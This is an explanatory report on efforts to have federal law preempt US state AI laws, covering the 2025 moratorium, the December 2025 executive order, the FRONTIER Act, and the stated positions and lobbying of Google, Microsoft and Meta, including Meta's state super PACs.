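# Meta, Google and Microsoft on preempting state AI laws

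## What would preempting state AI laws mean, and what has been tried?

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress has passed no general statute on artificial intelligence, so many of the rules written specifically for AI in the United States come from the states. California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Other state laws cover particular uses of AI, such as companion chatbots. The technology industry calls these laws a patchwork and has pressed the federal government since 2025 to override them. Supporters often say preemption would help "Little Tech", the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's name for startups and small technology firms, as opposed to incumbents such as Meta, Google and Microsoft.

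### Why Congress can do it and a president alone cannot

Congress's power to preempt state laws comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which requires state judges to follow federal law when the two conflict. Congress also needs a constitutional basis for legislating on AI, and the obvious one is its power over interstate commerce, since a developer can build a model in one state and sell it in all fifty.

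Congress can preempt state laws by writing a clause that names the kinds it is displacing. Without such a clause, courts sometimes infer preemption because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because federal regulation is so thorough that it occupies a whole field. That field tends to be smaller than one might expect. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025), an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of nuclear power. Courts read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, and state laws motivated by worries about radiation, but they left many other state laws about the same plants in place.

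An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and it does not outrank a state statute. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but the suit succeeds only if a court finds that the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. A president can also tell agencies to withhold grants, within the limits Congress set for those grants. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress.

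### Three choices in every proposal

A preemption bill can override only state laws on AI development, or laws on both development and deployment. Development laws govern how companies build, test and release models. For example, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about their safety practices. Deployment laws govern how people and businesses use AI, such as in hiring, lending or chatbots for children. The boundary between the two is not always clear, and some of the later disputes were about where to draw it.

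Preemption can be permanent, or it can lapse after some years unless Congress renews it. In this report, "moratorium" means a federal ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, with or without federal rules in their place.

Precedents vary widely in what replaces the preempted state laws. Bullock compares two older statutes. Federal law on medical devices bars states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones. This preemption is very broad, but it comes with an intricate federal regime. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 preempted state law more narrowly while cutting federal regulation. It stopped states from filling the gap only on airlines' "rates, routes, or services", so state laws on lost luggage and airport zoning still applied.

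Any federal rules can work as a ceiling or a floor. Under a ceiling, states may not demand more of companies than federal law does, while under a floor they may demand more but not less. A company that wants a single national rulebook needs a ceiling.

### The 2025 moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the first major attempt at preemption, a ten-year moratorium in that year's budget bill. It would have barred states and municipalities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, including laws on both development and deployment, without replacing them. Using the budget bill was attractive because the Senate can pass such bills by simple majority, while most legislation needs 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster.

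Over the following weeks, Bullock recounts, the moratorium's backers renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and added exceptions, including one for generally applicable laws, which treat AI the same as everything else. They also tied it to new money from a federal program that pays for broadband networks, so a state could now keep its AI laws if it gave up the new funds. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to strip the provision from the bill.

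The lopsided vote rejected only one version of preemption. Many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats continued to call preemption a priority, but it had become hard to defend very broad preemption with no federal policy at all, a combination Bullock considers unprecedented. Bullock's objection is mostly historical. A few years after the first homes had electric light, nobody could have worked out which electrical rules should be federal and which local, and a comparable ban at that stage would have left the federal government licensing electricians. Bullock concedes that premature state regulation can lock a young technology into a bad path, and that Congress is now so slow that waiting to preempt one narrow category at a time may mean never doing it. Still, in Bullock's reading, the state AI laws in force in late 2025 placed no significant burden on anyone, so the harm that a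 moratorium would prevent was speculative.

On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. They had not published a text when Bullock wrote, so it is hard to say where the attempt falls among the three choices. Bullock guessed that it would resemble the summer's moratorium and probably fail, and it did not produce a preemption statute.

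### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It used the two tools available to an order, lawsuits and funding conditions. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the same broadband money at issue in the budget fight. The "onerous" category can include both development and deployment laws. The order contained no federal rules to replace the state ones.

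Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered within days that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast traced what happened next in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and so far the record supports Butler's reading more than the administration's. The most prominent test was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, over which the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a lighter law based on notices, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The administration could fairly call that a practical success, since EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. But the change left the legal question unresolved, and the sequence of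 events alone doesn't show how much the lawsuits contributed to it.

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

The order did not discourage all states from legislating. Six months after Trump's warning, states were increasingly regulating AI, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

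The White House meanwhile asked Congress for a statute, since an executive order cannot take the place of one. Its legislative framework of March 20, 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, as "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but let them keep enforcing general laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers. States could also still control zoning for AI infrastructure and their own governments' use of AI.

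### The Great American AI Act draft and its successor

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the draft would bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The bar would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Development means "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment". States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws on what happens after release, such as those on companion chatbots.

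Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal rules. Large frontier developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and be audited twice a year by federally licensed private verifiers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The plan, reporting and audit requirements would also expire after three years. The sponsors borrowed heavily from California's and New York's frontier laws and a similar Illinois bill, all of which the draft could have preempted.

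The draft's federal duties applied to frontier developers, but its bar on state laws covered the development of any model. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of every size to post summaries of their training data, and a Q&A from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists it among the laws the draft would override. The draft's reporting rules exempted startups and open-source developers, so for them nothing would have replaced the state requirement. The Q&A also lists part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video, which many people would consider a rule about use rather than development. The draft offered voluntary standards in its place.

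Bullock had argued the year before that preemption should extend about as far as the federal rules that come with it. So in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but worse than nothing as written because its preemption was too sweeping. House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

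On July 23 the sponsors introduced a bill with narrower preemption, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte describes as part of the same broader framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier models, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The sponsors evidently meant to include laws already in force, although "new" could be read as sparing them, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier statutes as the clause's targets. The summary gives no expiry date for the bar.

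It does give exact sizes for the developers covered. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The dollar figures include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Transparency reports; reporting of critical safety incidents |
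| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published risk framework; yearly independent audit; federal registration |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model would normally fall below all three thresholds. Congress would replace state rules on the most expensive AI development with federal rules for roughly the same companies.

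### Where things stand in early December 2026

No federal statute preempts state AI laws. The executive order has not led to a court ruling that any state AI law is preempted, and the FTC's statement is still a proposal.

The White House's talks with senators have not led to a law either. In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) relayed an Axios report that Senator Marsha Blackburn was drafting a package that would have blocked state AI regulation for three years in exchange for online safety measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and age verification. By September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate deal with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar. It would override state AI laws, legally require developers to guard against catastrophic risks, and let the federal government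 block the release of unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That would be the strongest federal replacement yet attached to preemption, but the negotiators had published no text. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January.

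As of early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) showed no House action on the FRONTIER Act since its referral to committee in July. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The November election then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, as Giella (2026) notes in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. On November 19 Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that are less protective. Broadband Breakfast points out that the outline leaves open who would decide whether a state law is more protective. California or New York could again set stricter requirements for companies than federal law does.

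A bill that has not passed by early January expires when the old Congress ends, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Any bill the new majorities pass will also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

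## What have Google and Microsoft asked for?

Google asked for preemption in its own name in March 2025, two months before the House passed its moratorium, and Microsoft did so that June. Both companies asked mainly for preemption of state laws on frontier models, which is much narrower than the moratorium. Yet the Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for both were working to get the moratorium through the Senate.

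### Google's comments of March 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited public comments on an AI Action Plan, its program for keeping the United States ahead in AI. Companies used their comments to list what they wanted from the federal government. Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) makes its request about state laws in one paragraph. Most of the document covers other subjects, such as energy for data centers, export controls and copyright.

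Google described the state laws it wanted preempted in three different ways. In the summary at the front, it wanted federal policy to preempt a "chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development". In the paragraph making the request, it asked the administration to support preemption of "state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". In the heading above that paragraph, it more broadly opposed a patchwork of state laws "especially for frontier AI development". The word "especially" suggests that Google would have welcomed preemption of other state AI laws too.

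The scope of the request depends on what "affect" means. A state law on how developers test frontier models plainly affects those models. Arguably, so does a law on companion chatbots, which may run on a frontier model, or a law on hiring software that runs on Gemini, Google's own model. If those laws count, the request would cover a good deal of state law on how AI is deployed.

The narrower reading fits the rest of the filing better. Google said that preemption would secure a national framework for frontier models "focused on protecting national security", and there is no obvious reason for such a framework to displace a state's hiring rules. In a separate passage on uses of AI, Google wanted regulators to build on the existing rules for each sector and intervene only where necessary, and it didn't mention preemption. Google's blog summary of the filing also referred to state rules "on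 frontier AI development".

On a narrow reading, Google's request would have stopped states from passing bills like SB 1047, the California safety bill for the largest AI developers that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have adopted since. States would have kept their laws on hiring, lending and chatbots, and they could still have regulated the development of models below the frontier. In that respect, the request was narrower than the later draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered the development of any model. Some laws are still hard to classify, such as California's AB 2013 on training-data summaries, which affects frontier models but applies to developers of every size.

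Some press coverage dropped the word "frontier". Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) listed Google's request as "pre-emption of state-level AI laws", which describes the House moratorium better than it describes Google's filing.

Google was vague about what would replace the state laws. It wanted the Commerce Department and its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to create voluntary technical evaluations for major AI risks. It opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's safeguards, and it argued that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse a model. It set no time limit on preemption and didn't say that the federal framework had to exist before preemption took effect. This comes close to permanent preemption with mostly voluntary federal measures. Still, according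 to Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, Google would accept federal regulation that focused on specific applications, while OpenAI wanted a voluntary framework in place of any federal legislation.

At the end of its paragraph on state laws, Google went beyond AI laws and asked for "a national approach to privacy" because differing state laws create uncertainty about compliance. Meyer read this as a request to preempt state privacy laws as well. The request is hard to read any other way, since a federal law that let states add their own requirements would leave the differences in place.

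State privacy laws also cover businesses unrelated to AI, but they matter for training models. Google said that privacy, copyright and patent law can impede access to training data, and it wanted federal law to treat publicly available information differently from data that identifies a person. A federal privacy statute on those terms would help Google's AI business even if it didn't mention AI. The moratorium probably would not have provided the same benefit, at least after its backers exempted generally applicable laws.

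### Google's paper of June 2026

Fifteen months later, Google wanted much more federal regulation and was much less explicit about the states. The main proposal in Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) is a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. One of Google's models for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission's supervision. Google says such bodies write and enforce binding rules for their members, and a government agency has the final veto.

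Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The initial test could be 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure as in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. NIST or the FARO would then replace it with a test of what a model can do, such as give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Each member would publish a safety framework setting out its risk thresholds, its protections against theft of unreleased models and its plans for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, it would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. At first, outside auditors would check each year only whether the company had followed its own procedures. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, they would test the models against them. Companies could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO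 in confidence. Industry representatives would sit on the FARO's board alongside independent directors, so the regulated companies would help write their own rules.

Google's paper never uses the word "preempt". The closest it comes is a statement that the federal government should eventually be "the lead jurisdiction" where national security is at stake. The federal government could lead by setting minimum standards that states could exceed. But Google also writes that the leading labs need "a unified framework" for safety, security, incident reporting and transparency, and a framework is no longer unified if New York can add to it. Google probably still wants states to defer to federal rules on frontier safety eventually and is putting it more softly. Most of its wording would also fit a proposal for federal minimum standards alone.

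Google also says in the paper that it has supported state legislation requiring frontier safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but it doesn't name the bills. The description fits the kind of law that the FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, would displace. A company can consistently back such a law in a state and want Congress to supersede it later, especially if it expects the federal version to be much the same. Google's list of subjects for frontier regulation overlaps heavily with the three areas in the FRONTIER Act, but this is not an endorsement of the bill or its preemption clause.

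Google wants several federal requirements for uses of AI below the frontier. Chatbots would have to remind minors that they are not people, avoid game-like rewards and direct users to help when a conversation turns to self-harm. Companies would have to put watermarks in AI-generated media. Some states already have laws on these subjects, and Google doesn't say whether the federal rules should replace them. Google has also stopped asking for a national approach to privacy and now writes about building on existing privacy laws.

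### Microsoft's statements in 2025

Microsoft initially said less about state laws than Google did. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a June 2025 newsletter article, reports that Microsoft never formally opposed SB 1047, though it said it would prefer a national law.

Microsoft also submitted comments on the AI Action Plan. Obsolete reports that they did not mention preemption, and other descriptions of the filing are consistent with this. Axios listed requests for investment in infrastructure, training in AI skills and access to data. Microsoft later told senators that it had urged the government to rely on existing cybersecurity standards instead of developing duplicative policies, which does not directly concern state law. These descriptions don't cover the whole filing, so the evidence that Microsoft left out preemption comes mostly from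 Obsolete.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified on May 8, 2025 before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, was planning a bill to prevent "needless state overregulation". In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked for faster federal permits, more electricians, research funding, open government data and looser limits on chip exports. He did not ask Congress to do anything about state AI laws. He compared levels of government only once at the hearing, when he said that state and local permits for data centers typically took six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months.

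Cruz raised the subject of state AI laws. He asked how harmful it would be to require government approval of AI in advance, as he said Europe did, and Smith warned against such requirements, "including at state levels". Cruz's final question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some form of federal preemption. Smith's answer in the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), begins with "Yes". He added that many details still needed work, and that it would help the industry if the federal government could lead, especially on "product safety and pre-release reviews".

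It is easy to read too much into that answer. Cruz had offered two different things joined by "or", and Smith did not choose between them. The learning period in the question would have stopped states from issuing comprehensive regulation. The moratorium that House Republicans published a few days later went much further and also covered existing laws. The subjects that Smith singled out for federal leadership belong to development law. The Associated Press reporters Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI*, called the answer "measured support", which seems right. They also saw a change of tone, because five years earlier Smith had praised Microsoft's home state of Washington for a "significant breakthrough" in regulating facial recognition.

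Microsoft made the patchwork argument more fully in its written answers after the hearing, but about privacy laws. Replying to Senator Maria Cantwell, the company cited an estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses. It added that it had wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law since 2005. The $1 trillion figure appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's record as an "industry estimate" from the think tank ITIF. It covers privacy compliance across the whole economy and can't be applied to state AI laws.

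Microsoft made its clearest statement in June 2025, through Fred Humphries, who ran its US government affairs. He warned of 50 states with 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and said that "we support federal preemption on frontier models and their security and safety". States could still act "in areas where they have traditionally exercised authority". Humphries did not list those areas, but consumer protection and employment are obvious candidates, and most laws on deploying AI would fall under headings like these. Microsoft's position was therefore close to the narrow reading of Google's filing and far from the moratorium then before the Senate. Humphries did not say whether federal safety rules had to be in place before state ones were preempted, which was the main dispute that month.

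### The Guardian's correction about Eric Horvitz

The Humphries statement appeared in a corrected Guardian article, *Regulation ‘done properly’ can help with AI progress, says Microsoft chief scientist*. In June 2025 the newspaper had wrongly reported in a headline that Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, thought Trump's plan to ban state AI regulation would "hold us back", which would have put him at odds with the company. On June 24 it rewrote the headline and the text, quoted more of what Horvitz had said and added the comment from Humphries.

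At a meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, Horvitz said scientists needed to talk to officials who might be making statements like "no regulation, this is going to hold us back". In the fuller quotation, "hold us back" is the complaint of people who oppose regulation, and Horvitz replies that guidance and controls, "done properly", can speed the field up.

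Horvitz therefore did not condemn the ban on state laws, and the remarks that the Guardian quotes don't address which level of government should regulate. Someone can consistently think that good regulation speeds AI up and that it should come from Washington. The newspaper kept a line about an "apparent contradiction" between Horvitz's remarks and Microsoft's reported lobbying. That line has some merit, because the moratorium came without any federal rules, and it is hard to see how that would lead to regulation done properly. But his remarks are in tension with the moratorium in particular, and Humphries had endorsed something narrower.

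### The reported lobbying for the moratorium

The Guardian and Obsolete both relayed the Financial Times report on the lobbying, so they don't corroborate each other. According to the Guardian, Microsoft was part of a drive, along with Google, Meta and Amazon, to get the Senate to enact the ten-year moratorium. According to Obsolete, a lobbyist working on behalf of the four companies was pushing for it. The difference matters somewhat because one lobbyist acting for four companies could be working through a trade association, and would then take instructions from the association rather than from each company.

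If the report is right, the simplest explanation is that the companies publicly asked for preemption of state laws on frontier AI, then supported the broader moratorium once someone else proposed it. An unnamed tech lobbyist gave Obsolete a similar account, saying that the large companies all wanted blanket deregulation but avoided requesting it directly because they worried it would look greedy. The lobbyist called the moratorium a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, not the big companies. A political consultant advising the moratorium's opponents described Microsoft's lobbying against state safety rules as "pretty tame" compared with that of Andreessen Horowitz and Meta.

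This testimony is anonymous, and at least the consultant was working for the other side. The signed statements aren't neutral evidence either, because they are what the companies wanted the public to hear. Politico had reported in May, in a passage Obsolete quotes, that "nobody quite knows what to ask for". Companies that had not settled their positions could have sent mixed signals without planning to. Humphries's statement neither confirmed nor denied the lobbying, and Google did not reply to Obsolete's questions.

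INCOMPAS, an internet and telecommunications trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the moratorium. Another association, TechNet, had proposed a different one in March 2025, two days before Google filed its comments. According to Obsolete, TechNet asked for a moratorium on state legislation about "the development of frontier AI models until national standards are adopted". The House version was not limited to frontier development and would not have ended when federal standards were adopted. TechNet's members include Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Microsoft.

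A company that belongs to an association helps pay for its lobbying and usually has some say in what it asks for, so the company can probably accept the association's position. Associations also let companies lobby without using their own names, and Obsolete reports that the big technology firms often preferred to pursue preemption this way. But an association has to find a position that all kinds of members will tolerate. TechNet (2025) describes its members as including developers, deployers, users and researchers of AI, whose interests in state regulation differ. A member that disagrees can argue inside the association or keep quiet.

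A company's position can be far from its trade association's, so the association's requests are weak evidence of what the company wants. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet when TechNet asked for a halt to state frontier laws, but Anthropic's own Action Plan comments did not mention preemption, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

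TechNet's comments add little about Google's position, because Google made a similar request about frontier laws under its own name. INCOMPAS's campaign is more informative, because neither Google nor Microsoft had publicly asked for the moratorium it supported. The campaign suggests that neither company objected strongly enough to stop the association, which partly supports the Financial Times report, but it doesn't show that either wanted all of the moratorium's terms.

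Money given to think tanks is even weaker evidence. The idea of a "learning period moratorium" seems to go back to a May 2024 post by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, and Obsolete notes that Google is one of the institute's funders. Amazon is another, but in its own Action Plan comments it complained of a growing patchwork without asking for preemption.

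## What has Meta asked for, and what are its state super PACs for?

In March 2025 Meta asked the Trump administration for preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", a looser request than Google's. After the Senate rejected the moratorium that summer, Meta put $65 million into super PACs for state elections and later took $25 million back. These super PACs help elect the people who write state laws, not those who could preempt them. State laws include those on data centers and children's use of apps, which the preemption proposals of 2026 would mostly leave alone.

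### The Action Plan comments

Meta used most of its comments on the AI Action Plan to argue for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which Meta calls "open source", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Platformer drew on a copy of the filing that Meta supplied. Meta warned that export controls on such models would let "Chinese companies like DeepSeek" set the standard on which the world builds. It also wanted an executive order declaring that training AI on copyrighted data is fair use. By Platformer's count, the word "safety" did not appear in the filing.

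Meta asked for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda", as quoted by Obsolete. It warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

In their own comments, Google and the trade association TechNet mainly defined the laws they wanted to block by subject, namely frontier models. A reader can usually tell from a state bill whether it concerns frontier models. Meta's test depends on what the current administration wants. Under that test, a state law on hiring software could be blocked even if it had nothing to do with frontier models, while a state law on frontier safety could be allowed if the administration liked it. The same law could also be blocked under one president and allowed under the next.

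This test would be difficult to turn into law. An agenda is neither a statute nor a regulation, so Congress would have to write the agenda into a statute or let an agency decide which state laws conflict with it. Such an agency would have much more power than the officials carrying out Trump's December 2025 order.

Meta may not have meant its phrase as a worked-out legal test. The administration had said its plan would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hindering innovation, and companies writing to an administration tend to borrow its language. Still, the request as worded covers deployment laws as well as development laws. It is narrower than the House moratorium only because it would spare state AI laws that the administration didn't object to.

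Meta's emphasis on open weights may be one reason for it to worry about laws on AI development in particular. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. A state law that held developers responsible for later misuse would therefore be harder on Meta than on a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

This reason now applies to less of what Meta builds. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that some of Meta's largest new models would remain proprietary. But Meta released new open-weight models that August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticized US "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs", according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

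### American Edge's advertising

American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, ran ads supporting the moratorium in June 2025. According to Obsolete, the group told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on cable and digital ads. Its ads around that time showed American manufacturers using AI, and one manufacturer said, "we can't let China get the upper hand". Obsolete calls American Edge a "dark money" group, meaning that it spends money on politics without disclosing its donors.

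Meta's web page about its political engagement lists American Edge among the outside groups the company worked with in 2025, along with INCOMPAS, the association that also campaigned for the moratorium. Meta adds that working with a group does not mean endorsing its policies. That is believable for most of the list, which includes groups as different as Access Now, a digital rights organization, and the libertarian Cato Institute. It is less convincing for American Edge, to which Meta has given tens of millions of dollars, because a group with one very large funder, unlike a trade association with many members, has a strong reason to keep that funder happy.

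Obsolete doesn't report that Meta paid for these particular ads or approved them. But Meta probably did want the moratorium, since the Financial Times reported that it was among the companies lobbying for one.

### Two super PACs for state elections

A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from companies, associations and individuals and spend them on advertising for or against candidates, but it may not give money to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. Meta's super PACs work on state races, such as those for governor and the legislature.

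In August 2025 Meta launched its first state super PAC, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose first four initials spell "Meta", and pledged tens of millions of dollars to support tech-friendly candidates in the state. The second, the American Technology Excellence Project, followed in September and covers the rest of the country. According to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, Meta again promised "tens of millions" and hired Brian Baker, a Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run it.

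Meta set up the second super PAC to defend US technology companies and leadership, advocate for progress in AI, and put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Only the second of these aims is specifically about AI. Rachel Holland, a Meta spokesperson, said the super PAC was a response to 1,100 poorly crafted state proposals on technology that year, which could hurt the United States in its AI race with China.

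The 1,100 figure is for bills introduced, and far fewer become law. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) counted five states that had passed significant AI-related laws by that August. But bills pass more easily in statehouses than in Congress, as Axios points out, so a company might reasonably worry about them before they pass.

Meta has since added two more committees, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. An earlier version of its political engagement page listed only the original two.

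### The money and the races

Meta gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to the California committee. Those sums add up to the $65 million that the press reports for all four committees, so the two newer ones probably draw on the same money.

Meta's federal PAC gave about a hundredth as much to current members of Congress, $663,200 between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, which explains part of the gap. But companies can fund super PACs that work on federal races, so the law did not force Meta to concentrate on the states.

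Meta then took back more than a third of the money. The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in July and August 2026, and the California committee refunded $3 million in August, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). The refunds reduced Meta's net contributions to $40 million, including whatever the committees had already spent. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them.

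The committees supported both Democrats and Republicans in the primaries, especially in states that were considering AI legislation or moratoriums on data centers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. In California, Meta's committee had spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor, by mid-October.

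Becerra's nomination doesn't show that the money worked. Candidates for governor of California have many other supporters, and a super PAC that wants influence has good reason to back likely winners. Other AI super PACs had a poor record in close federal races that year. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a Fortune tally in which most of the Republicans they supported in the closest contests lost, whichever side of the industry's dispute over regulation the money came from. The comparison is loose because those were different committees and offices, but it gives no reason to assume that Meta's spending decided anything.

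Election results could also miss the main effect of super PAC spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study of the industry's election spending, argues that super PAC money can affect who is able to run and whether a new officeholder supports a bill that the donors oppose. A list of wins and losses wouldn't show that a legislator dropped an AI bill to avoid attack ads. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure, because legislators drop bills for many reasons.

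Meta says it supports candidates who already share its positions and expects nothing in return for a contribution. Tiffany Muller, who runs the campaign finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune that AI-aligned super PACs "are expecting a return on that investment". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can benefit from helping elect people who already agree with it without asking any of them for a favor.

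### Electing legislators and overriding them

Meta's state super PACs and preemption both target state AI regulation, but the super PACs try to change who writes state law, whereas preemption removes the state's power to write it. State legislators have no vote in Congress, so no state law would have been preempted even if every candidate Meta supported had won. Even so, press accounts often treat the super PACs as part of the push for preemption. CIO Dive, for example, grouped the American Technology Excellence Project with the failed moratorium as efforts "targeting state AI regulation".

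Those wins also wouldn't have ended the "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" that Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, complained of when the second super PAC launched. Friendlier legislatures in some states could make the inconsistency worse, for instance if Texas loosened its rules and New York didn't.

California may be a partial exception. Obsolete notes that companies typically follow the strictest rules that apply to them, so one large, strict state can in effect set the rules for the whole country. That might be why Meta gave $20 million to a committee for California alone.

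Friendly state legislators can also pass laws that Meta wants, which preemption can't do. Meta advocates for laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Much of that work would fall on Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, rather than on Meta. The super PAC's aim of "putting parents in charge" closely resembles Meta's case for these laws, although the PAC's launch announcement did not mention them. Broad preemption of state laws on children and technology would prevent states from passing them.

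### Is Meta insuring itself against failure in Congress?

The super PACs could be insurance in case Congress never preempts state AI laws, because they could help elect friendlier state legislatures. The timing fits this explanation, since Meta launched both within three months of the Senate's vote against the moratorium. Bloomberg Government reported in August 2025 that Meta was still pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that there would clearly be no federal regulation and that "the sphere of influence is the state house".

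But Meta would have reasons to spend money on state elections even if Congress preempted every state law on AI development. Its committees cover much more than the laws Congress would preempt, so they seem to be more than insurance against preemption failing. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, where officials have clashed over whether to regulate such projects because of the state's water shortage, and the legislature is due to take up the issue in 2027. The White House's framework would leave zoning for AI infrastructure to the states. Trump's executive order also exempts child safety from preemption, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, and this has encouraged states to regulate companion chatbots.

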